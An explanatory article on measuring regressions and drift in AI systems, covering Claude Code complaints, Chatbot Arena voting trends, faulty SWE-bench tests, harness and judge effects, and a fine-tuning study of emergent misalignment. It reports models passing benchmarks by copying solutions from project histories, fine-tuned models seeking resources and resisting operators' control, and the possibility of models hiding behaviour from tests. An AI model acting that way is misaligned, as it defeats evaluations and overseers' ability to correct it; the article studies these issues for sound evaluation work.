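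A script that catches phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This count deserves less weight than it received, because the user wrote the script in response to the behaviour and added each phrase after an incident. A detector built from the failures of one period will naturally find more of them in that period.

The audit links the decline to Anthropic hiding Claude's reasoning from users, a change it rolled out between 5 and 12 March. Cherny said that hiding the reasoning did not affect how the model worked. The lower effort setting took effect one day before the rollout began, so the logs alone cannot separate the effects of the two changes. InfoQ writes that the symptoms in the audit closely match all three causes Anthropic gave, but the audit's data end two weeks before the length limit appeared and include only the first week of the reasoning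 bug. At most, the audit supports Anthropic's account of what happened in March.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power at busy times. That would make reasoning shorter during working hours, but the audit estimated that after 8 March it was about 18% shorter outside them. The audit still suggested rationing because some evening hours looked worse. A few bad hours are weak evidence when 24 are compared and some have very few samples.

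### A daily tracker with 50 cases

Independent testing avoids some of these problems. After the 2025 postmortem, a group called MarginLab began running the public version of Claude Code every day on part of SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of programming tasks. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying it has no affiliation with any model provider. Because the tracker runs the same program customers use, it could in principle detect a change in the system prompt or the default effort, which a test of the bare API would miss.

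Its sample is small. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the change in pass rate that the tracker needs for significance at the 5% level:

| Period | Cases | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 points |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points |

The length limit was in effect for four days. The tracker would have run about 200 cases in that time, too few to detect a three-point fall. Even with four weeks of data, it would miss a real three-point fall more than a quarter of the time. It would probably never trigger the bug in resumed sessions unless its tasks paused for an hour. A flat line on such a chart is therefore good evidence against a collapse, but it provides little evidence about the kind of fault Anthropic described in April.

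Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots daily results for Claude Code next to those for OpenAI's Codex. Codex serves as a control, as ChatGPT-4o did in the retest of ChatGPT-5.

Some users also cited lower benchmark scores as proof of a decline, but the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the earlier and later runs had used different test sets. Techzine reports that he saw only small differences on the tasks both runs shared.

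### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Complaints can also increase when the model hasn't changed, because users come to expect more. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured this on Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes that one is better, that they tie or that both are bad.

The study uses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that should not have changed, either dated snapshots or models with published weights. It estimates

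share of "both are bad" votes = *α*ₚ + *βt*,

where *t* is the number of months since the start and *α*ₚ is a separate constant for each pair of models. Since every pair has its own constant, a mix that shifts towards weaker or stronger models cannot produce the trend *β*. Only changes in the verdicts on the same two models count.

The estimate of *β* is 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, against an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters had become harder to satisfy, but when they did pick a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the year as at the start.

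The trend also appears when Chen and colleagues follow the same voters over time (1.90 points a month), so the arrival of new, harsher voters cannot fully explain it. It remains after controls for prompt language, prompt difficulty and website changes, with estimates between 0.97 and 2.61 points. But the records contain no prompt text, so users may have started asking harder questions in ways the controls missed. The voters had also chosen to compare chatbots, and the data end in August 2024, a year before the first Claude incident.

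The study's title claims more than its design can support. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 models whose providers could have changed them, and complaints about those models are the most likely to be justified. They do show that a slow rise in dissatisfaction is poor evidence of a regression. Users' rising standards affect all models gradually, so they cannot explain a jump in complaints within a week or Thai words in an English answer.

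Reports therefore deserve more weight when they arrive suddenly, concern one version or platform, and describe something an engineer can count or reproduce. A team should log the time, product version and settings of each report and compare them with its list of recent changes. That comparison could have pointed Anthropic to its load balancer on 29 August 2025.

Ratings from users or paid graders need a further correction, and the Arena data show that it can work. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 appeared to get significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly trend in votes on pairs of other models, the average decline fell to 0.19 points a month.

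A team can do the same with saved answers. Suppose graders accept 80% of a product's answers in January and 74% in June. If the team mixes in a fixed set of old answers without labelling them, and acceptance of those falls from 85% to 80%, five points of the six-point drop probably come from the graders. The remaining point may come from the product or may be noise. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the raw figure as well, since users whose needs have grown really are less satisfied.

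## SWE-bench Verified: failures that came from the tests

SWE-bench Verified grades answers with a program, so its standard does not rise over time as human voters' standards do. But a fixed standard can be wrong from the start, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 partly because many of its tests reject correct answers.

### How the benchmark scores a code change

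Each of the 500 tasks comes from an issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue's text and the project's code from before a programmer fixed the issue. It has to change the code without seeing the tests.

The harness then runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set already pass on the original code and should still pass after the fix, so a failure there means the model broke something else. The model solves the task only if every test in both sets passes, so one faulty test is enough to reject a correct solution.

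The tests come from the project itself, where a programmer wrote them to check one fix, so they can depend on details that another correct fix would not share. In 2024, OpenAI identified overly specific tests and vague issue descriptions as problems with the original SWE-bench. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

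Many faults survived that review, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

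| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the solution that the issue does not specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the issue does not ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One issue asks that a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails with an import error. Another task comes from a fix that resolved three issues. The task description covers only one of them, and models that fixed it often failed the tests for the other two.

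The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. An earlier estimate for Epoch AI was lower, at 5–10%. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, extrapolated it after reading 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judging 14 invalid. They considered their own reading strict, so careful reviewers can evidently differ considerably on what counts as a fault. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, although Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still gives the older estimate.

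The research organisation METR (2026) asked maintainers, the programmers who run these projects, to review rejected patches (code changes) for 27 tasks. By contrast with OpenAI, they found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task. The two results need not conflict, because a patch can be wrong even when the test is also faulty. With only 27 tasks, METR's result is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

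### Why faulty cases collect among the failures

As a system improves, it stops failing the sound cases but keeps failing the faulty ones. Suppose that 80 of 500 cases are faulty and reject every answer:

| Sound cases solved | Failures on sound cases | Failures on faulty cases | Faulty share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 252 | 80 | 24% |
| 80% | 84 | 80 | 49% |
| 95% | 21 | 80 | 79% |

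If a share *f* of the cases is faulty and the system fails all of those but solves a share *a* of the sound ones, faulty cases make up *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)) of its failures. This fraction grows as *a* rises, so a team with a strong system should read the persistent failures before blaming the model. For each one, it can check whether a competent person who saw only the model's input could have known what the test requires.

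A case that has always failed cannot explain a recent drop in the pass rate, but a narrow test can also cause new failures. If a new model version uses a different function name, it will fail a test that the old version happened to pass, even though both solutions work. After a drop, it makes sense to first read the cases whose results changed.

### Signs of training on the answers

Faulty tests can also reveal when a model passed by using memorized details of the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

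OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks. The experiment is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the benchmark in training, but it does not show how many points this added to their scores.

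OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

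The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that cover too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Some models also passed by copying solutions from the projects' version histories, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the date of the issue.

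### Auditing passes as well as failures

An audit that reads only failures can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose a system passes 150 of 200 cases, and a reviewer finds that 20 of the 50 failures were correct answers. The score rises from 75% to 85%. The reviewer then reads a random sample of 50 passes and finds that five were wrong. If the same 10% error rate holds for all 150 passes, 15 of them are wrong, and the corrected score is

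(150 − 15 + 20) / 200 = 77.5%.

Most of the apparent correction has disappeared. The result is also imprecise, because five errors in 50 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 22%. The corrected score could therefore be anywhere from about 69% to 83%. A larger sample of passes would narrow the range.

METR's main study checked whether patches that passed the tests were good enough to merge. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human patches. After METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would still have refused to merge roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

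Only some of these rejections reveal faulty tests. Others concerned code quality, which the tests do not measure, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. By the benchmark's own standard, only patches that failed to fix the issue or broke other code were false passes. A team auditing its passes should record the reason for each rejection so that it can distinguish faulty tests from a reviewer's stricter standard.

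A team comparing two versions of a system has to review both versions' failures in the same way. Suppose the old version passed 150 of 200 cases and the new one passed 140. If the team reads only the new version's 60 failures and excuses 15 of them, the new version appears to beat the old one, 155 to 150. But the old version's failures may include just as many faulty cases. It is safer to repair or remove each faulty case and then rescore both versions on the same set, preferably with reviewers who don't know which version produced which output.

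### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The harness can matter even more than the tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. In September 2026 its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations to make room for more.

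The two headline figures also come from different settings for reasoning effort. The full results allow a comparison at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing only the harness shifts the score by 36 points. The measured effect of the effort setting also depends on the harness. It is up to 45 points with the Standard harness but only about three with the Provider Adapter, where scores are too close to 100% to show much difference. A team that tests a cheaper effort setting in a simplified harness may therefore misjudge how that setting will perform in its product.

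OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The Claude Code bug of spring 2026 caused a similar loss of reasoning in a product. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

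Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points, not 92. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare providers on equal terms, and the other harness to see what a model can do with its provider's own tools. For monitoring a product, the relevant harness is the one the product uses. When that harness changes, the team needs to rerun a model on the new version before comparing results. In February 2026, after a major harness upgrade significantly raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI retested key models and removed the older results from its default chart.

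### Memory limits and crashed runs

The computer that runs the tests can cause a smaller shift. In experiments with Terminal-Bench, Anthropic traced many crashes to how its servers enforced memory limits. The servers guaranteed each task a set amount of memory and stopped the task as soon as it used more, so a brief spike could end a run that was going well. Anthropic recommends a separate, higher limit for stopping a task. Three times the guaranteed amount worked for Terminal-Bench, but the right multiple will vary between suites.

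Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found that five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. It advises scepticism about gaps of less than three points between published scores unless the tests ran on matching machines. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model's servers responded more slowly when busy, but they did not measure this.

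A log should record crashes separately from wrong answers. But leaving crashed runs out of the score would overcorrect, because most of the tasks that crashed under Anthropic's tightest limits would have failed anyway. Rerunning them with adequate memory is fairer. If some tasks never run reliably, the team should exclude them for every version. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and notes that OpenAI used 477 for o3, so two scores with the same benchmark name can cover different tasks.

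### The same outputs under three judge prompts

When the judge is a language model, editing its prompt can change the pass rate even when the outputs stay the same. Yuchen Zhu demonstrated this in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper. Zhu stored outputs from three providers' models and had each provider's model judge those of the other two, which gave six groups of eight outputs. Each output had to contain three sections, and the judge scored it out of ten.

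For one group, ChatGPT judged the same eight Gemini outputs with three versions of the judge's prompt:

| Judge prompt | Outputs failed for missing structure | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 8 of 8 | 0.0 |
| v1 | 0 of 8 | 8.0 |
| v2 | 0 of 8 | 10.0 |

The pass rate went from 0% to 100% while the system stayed the same, but eight outputs from one pair of models are not enough to estimate how large such shifts usually are. The prompts also produced different verdicts on whether an answer had the required sections, which an ordinary program could have checked more reliably.

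Changing the tested model's prompt had a similar effect on the chart. When Zhu made the instructions about structure implicit instead of explicit, structural failures rose from 8 to 34 of 48 outputs under the baseline judge, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. A team could not tell from the scores alone which of the two prompts someone had edited.

Replacing the judge model also carries risks. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced 3.1 in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, the new judge gave 93% of research proposals the same score. Its scores no longer separated good proposals from bad, though it still wrote specific comments on each one. After the switch, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different. A team that tracked only the average score would have concluded that the new judge was somewhat more lenient.

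Newer judges are not reliably more accurate either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared judges with reference labels, mostly human preferences, on four datasets. They used McNemar's test with Holm's correction to test 18 steps from one model to the next larger or newer one. Only two steps significantly improved accuracy, both from a very small Qwen model to a larger one. None of the nine steps between successive MiniMax releases did.

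### Rescoring stored outputs with both judges

A team needs the old outputs to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system. It should store each output with the case, the model, the judge's version and prompt, and the judge's full reply. For an agent, it should also store the final state of any files or database that the judge inspects. When the judge changes, the team scores the stored outputs with both the old and new judges. Any difference beyond the judges' run-to-run noise comes from the change of judge.

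Saving the full reply matters because the program that reads it can fail too. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But the program recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and it saved neither the raw text nor a count of these errors. Yang and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

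Rescoring measures how far the judges differ, but human labels are needed to find out which is closer to the truth. Suppose that people consider 80% of the stored outputs good:

| Judge | Share of good outputs it passes | Share of bad outputs it passes | Overall pass rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 95% | 20% | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| New | 92% | 5% | 74.6% | 92.6% |

The new judge is slightly more accurate, yet the pass rate falls by more than five points. If *g* and *b* are the shares of good and bad outputs that a judge passes, the team can estimate the true share of good outputs as

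(pass rate − *b*) / (*g* − *b*).

For the new judge this gives (0.746 − 0.05) / (0.92 − 0.05), or 80%, the same as for the old judge. The team estimates *g* and *b* from a labelled sample that includes both passes and failures, and it should repeat the estimate when the kind of output changes. People also make mistakes, as METR's maintainers did with the human patches, so at least two people should label some of the same outputs.

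This formula corrects the overall pass rate but not the verdicts on individual cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* therefore recommends running about 200 trial judgements on a fixed set of examples before using a new judge. The results show whether the team can convert the old scores or has to rescore the outputs. If nearly all outputs get the same score, the team should not use the new judge. The thresholds for these decisions were set after part of the data had been collected, but they gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of judges.

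A provider can also change a judge without notice. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation products, records the judge's identity with every run and compares new scores with two earlier periods. If the recorded name is an alias, it can stay the same when the model behind it changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. A set this small can reveal only a fairly large shift, but it is practical to run with every evaluation. If the scores do shift, Zhu advises against pooling those from before and after the change.

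## Fine-tuned models whose drift showed in only some tests

Even with a consistent judge and sound test cases, an evaluation can miss a change if no suite covers the behaviour that changed, or if the test runs the model with settings that keep the change out of its answers. Kaplan, who teaches computer science at Stanford, studied both problems by causing drift on purpose. In October 2026 he reported fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and then testing them mainly on questions unrelated to medicine.

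He had reason to expect an effect, because training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in GPT-4o after training on wrong advice in fields from law to car maintenance, so it also occurs in large commercial models.

### Known doses of change

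Kaplan used Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Each medical fine-tune used the same 6,000 questions. One version had only correct answers and another only subtly harmful ones. For the versions in between, he replaced a set share of the correct answers with harmful ones, and he calls this share the dose. The amount of training stayed the same, so the versions differ only in the content of their answers.

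He compared each harmful fine-tune with the fine-tune on correct advice, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model. After training on correct advice alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points, and the rate for Qwen with reasoning off fell by 31 points. Anyone comparing the harmful fine-tunes with the original models would have blamed the bad advice for these drops too.

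A team can test whether a suite detects drift by fine-tuning a model to change it by a known amount. It can run a similar check without training, for instance by deleting a rule from the system prompt and confirming that the score on the suite for that rule falls.

But the harmful share is only a rough measure of strength. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one 5% subset of the harmful examples led to a misalignment rate of 20%, while training on another subset of the same size led to a rate of as much as 60%.

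### Six paraphrases are not six cases

Kaplan built three suites:

- Self-interest: the model passes if it declines money, access or autonomy beyond what its task needs.
- Oversight: the model passes if it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it.
- Harmful requests: the model passes if it refuses.

The first two suites have 30 questions each, in six paraphrases. The third has 35 questions from the public benchmark HarmBench, each with only one wording. Each model answered everything twice, and another model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged the answers. Hedged or conditional answers count as failures.

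A model that asks for extra computing power under one of a question's six paraphrases will probably ask for it under the other five. If each question has *m* answers with an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the suite's score is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if the answers were independent. With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.4, this factor is 3, so 180 paraphrases provide as much evidence as 60 independent cases. In the comparisons for which Kaplan gives the factor, it ranged from 0.9 to 3.0.

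He therefore treats each question as an independent unit. To get an interval, a program draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, allowing repeats and keeping each question's paraphrases together. It calculates the difference between the two models on that draw, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of these differences.

Treating related questions as independent also understates the standard error on public benchmarks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined MGSM, which contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when he treated the 2,500 items as independent and 1.62 when he grouped the translations of each problem. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

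Paraphrases can check that a result does not depend on one wording, but new questions do more to improve precision. The judge caused only 2–16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons, so a better judge would have helped him little. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

### Comparing a model with itself

The two sets of answers from each model also provide a null test. Both come from the same model, so the true difference between them is zero, and a biased judge affects both equally. Kaplan ran this test on 40 configurations. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance. A much higher count would have meant that the intervals were too narrow.

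This test misses variation between sessions because both sets of answers come from the same session. The original Qwen scored 2.8 points lower on a later server than on the first (95% interval 0.3 to 5.6). Most of the gap disappeared when Kaplan set aside answers that took no position, such as those based on a misreading of the question. A team that compares today's score with one stored months ago could mistake such a gap for drift unless it reruns the old version too.

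A stricter null test also checks the software. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) included a method that speeds up a model but in theory doesn't change the probabilities of its outputs. If the scores differ anyway, the code is probably at fault. This check exposed two defects in Kaplan's own software that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

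### How much a result of "no change" can hide

For each result that showed no significant change, Kaplan gives a bound, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. The bounds for two of Qwen's self-interest results differ widely:

| Compared with correct advice | Change in points | 90% interval | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% harmful, reasoning on | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
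| 25% harmful, reasoning off | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | ±9.2 |

Neither change is statistically significant. The upper row is good evidence that any fall in these answers was small, but the lower row is compatible with both no change and a nine-point loss. A report that marks both as "no significant change" omits this difference, which matters to a team deciding whether to release.

Before running the test, the team should choose the largest fall it could accept, then check afterwards that the whole interval lies within that limit. Kaplan did this in his study of speed-up methods, where the limit was 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. In the drift study, he set no limit in advance and calculated the bounds afterwards.

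The smallest change the tests can detect depends partly on the model's initial pass rate. With reasoning on, Qwen passed about 95% of the self-interest cases and its answers varied little, so 30 questions were enough to reliably detect a drop of about 3 points. Qwen passed about 85% with reasoning off, and Llama passed about 63%. In those two cases, the same questions could detect only drops of at least 6.5 to 11 points. On the harmful-request suite, a change had to be at least 11 to 23 points to be detected.

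### A fall hidden by an average

Before the main experiments, Kaplan tested Qwen on seven dimensions of behaviour with 47 questions. After training on harmful advice alone, its overall score was 2.6 points lower than after correct advice (interval −8.2 to +2.4). But its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline.

Averaging scores across suites can hide a fall in one of them, because it shrinks the fall more than it shrinks the noise. Suppose a team has seven suites of equal size, and the change in each has a standard error of 3 points. One suite falls by 12 points and the others stay level. That fall is four standard errors, far more than chance would explain. The average falls by 12/7, or 1.7 points, and its standard error is 3/√7, or 1.1 points. The fall in the average is therefore 1.5 standard errors, which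 most teams would ignore.

When only one of *k* equal suites falls, averaging divides the size of the fall in standard errors by √*k*. Gains in other suites hide the fall further. If another suite improves by 6 points, the average falls by only 0.9 points, less than one standard error. Testing each suite separately would reveal the 12-point fall, even after correcting for seven tests.

Kaplan's overall score probably hid some gains too. If the seven dimensions counted equally, the falls in self-interest and oversight alone would have lowered the average by 4.9 points. The measured fall was smaller, so the other five must have risen by about 3 points on average, perhaps by chance.

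Kaplan writes that the overall score did not move, but the run was too small to show this, since the score's interval includes a fall of eight points. The run is also weak evidence that the other five dimensions stayed the same, because with about 25 cases each it could detect only large shifts. The main experiments are better evidence of uneven change. On a second judge's scale of 1 to 7, training Llama on 75% harmful advice lowered its scores by 1.28 for self-interest and 1.03 for refusal of harmful requests, while its oversight score rose by 0.12.

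Totals also hide differences between separate models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of models with nearly equal overall accuracy. Their totals differed by a median of 1.24 points, but the typical gap within subject categories was 4.7 points.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Whether Qwen's drift was visible depended mostly on a setting. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in points, compared with the fine-tune on correct advice:

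| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on (95% interval) | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 (−2.3 to +2.6) | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 (−3.3 to +1.5) | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 (−3.2 to +1.4) | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 (−13.6 to −4.2) | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 (−16.5 to −7.9) | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Qwen seemed to withstand the harmful training with reasoning on until harmful examples made up 90% of the data, but the same weights drifted steadily with reasoning off. Results were similar on medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of training. The model trained on 75% harmful advice gave harmful answers to 2% of them with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

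Reasoning also raised the score of the model trained on correct advice to about 97%, which leaves less room for differences to show. This explains only part of the gap. With reasoning off, the 75% dose lowered the share of aligned answers from 88% to 57%, which multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 5.3. If the odds had grown by the same factor with reasoning on, the share would have fallen by 12 points, to 84%, but Kaplan measured a drop of 1.2 points.

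A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate experiment, Kaplan stopped Qwen's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and had it answer. At the 75% dose, self-interest drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens, when the model usually hadn't finished reasoning.

Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots left a drift of 15 points, so having a reasoning phase may matter as well as its content. The evidence is thin, because only one of four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was significant. This explanation would fit with *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), which found that a reasoning model's choice to refuse or comply can largely be read from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning.

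Kaplan suggests two explanations. His training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning first. Reasoning may also give Qwen's original safety training more influence. He has not tested the first explanation, which he could do by fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning.

How Kaplan handled unfinished answers also affected the result. The fine-tuned models often used up their 8,000 tokens before answering. This happened at least once on 30% of the cases after correct advice and on 40% after harmful advice. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again. When he instead stopped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and kept the answer, the 75% dose showed a drift of about 4 points, so his retry rule had probably hidden some of the drift.

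Internal measurements also showed that Qwen had changed. Kaplan used a method from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) that tracks how far a model's internal activity moves in directions associated with traits such as power-seeking. At the 75% dose, the power-seeking measure had moved 71% of the way to its value at the full dose. But training on correct advice had already moved it about twice as far as the harmful content then did, so a shift in this measure alone does not show harm. Customers of a closed model can't use this method because they lack access to the model's internals, but they can learn much of the same by testing with reasoning off, if the provider allows it.

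### Recording and varying the reasoning setting

Reasoning can make a model look less safe. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) tested four Qwen3 models on three safety benchmarks, and all four did worse with reasoning on. The 32B model's misalignment rate on HarmBench was 30% with reasoning and under 5% without. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning increased risk in the smallest and largest Qwen3 models but reduced it in mid-sized ones. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and found only modest effects on refusals.

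These three studies measured how safe a model is in each mode, while Kaplan measured how far training had shifted it. A team can't predict from them which mode will look worse, so it should run the important suites in both and record the reasoning setting, the token limit and the rule for handling unfinished answers with every result. If that costs too much, the team should prioritize the mode customers use and can leave the other until the model or its fine-tuning changes.

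The reasoning setting can also change without the team changing it, as it did when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026. In ChatGPT, the tester may not control it at all. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI routes some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and that outsiders cannot use a program to test this routing at scale.

### From induced drift to provider updates

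Kaplan tested two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and did not test provider updates. The results do not establish 90% harmful data as a general threshold for the change. Most doses had only one training run, and each larger dose contained all the harmful examples from the smaller ones. The runs at 90%, 95% and 99% therefore shared most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate samples would be. Kaplan notes that Chua and colleagues had already found misaligned answers in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with reasoning turned on, but they trained it only on all-correct or all-harmful data.

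Kaplan chose the self-interest and oversight suites because those dimensions had moved most in the first run. Effects chosen this way tend to shrink when measured again, so he wrote new questions for the main experiments. In the original setting, the new questions confirmed only the self-interest finding. The self-interest fall shrank from 18 points to 12, and was 12 again in a second training run. The oversight fall shrank from 16 points to less than 3 with reasoning on, and he calls that result only suggestive.

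Kaplan is the only author, and he decided which answers count as aligned. To check the judge, he labelled 20 answers and an AI assistant labelled 60. Claude helped with the code, analysis and drafts. Kaplan has published the code and the score of every answer, so others can check the calculations, but independent reviewers might still disagree with him about which answers are aligned.

The models answer questions in a chat about what they would do, which may not predict what an agent does with real tools. The questions also look like test questions, with an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how test-like they seem. The models drifted no less on the most test-like questions than on the others, but this cannot rule out that a model is deliberately hiding its behaviour.

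Larger models can also pass ordinary tests while misbehaving in particular settings. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22% when the model was given a system prompt to format answers as Python code, which resembled the training data. The standard set has eight questions, so the exact rates may not hold for other questions, but the contrast is large and also appeared in GPT-4.1. A team that fine-tunes a model should therefore test it on cases that resemble the training data as well as on general ones.

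Uneven change also occurs in real provider updates. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically significant and the chance of passing had moved by at least 20 points. This rule almost never flagged a change in a null test that shuffled the answers between versions 1,000 times. In six of nine comparisons, the newer model had a higher average score but did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. Across all nine comparisons there were 202 reliable declines, and a single run of each model would have shown a change from pass to fail in only 87 of them.

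Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models had mixed results, so these rates may be higher than they would be on a stable regression set. They also kept reasoning effort at medium, so they did not test whether a provider's update can pass at one reasoning setting and fail at another.

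## A worked diagnosis of falls in two suites

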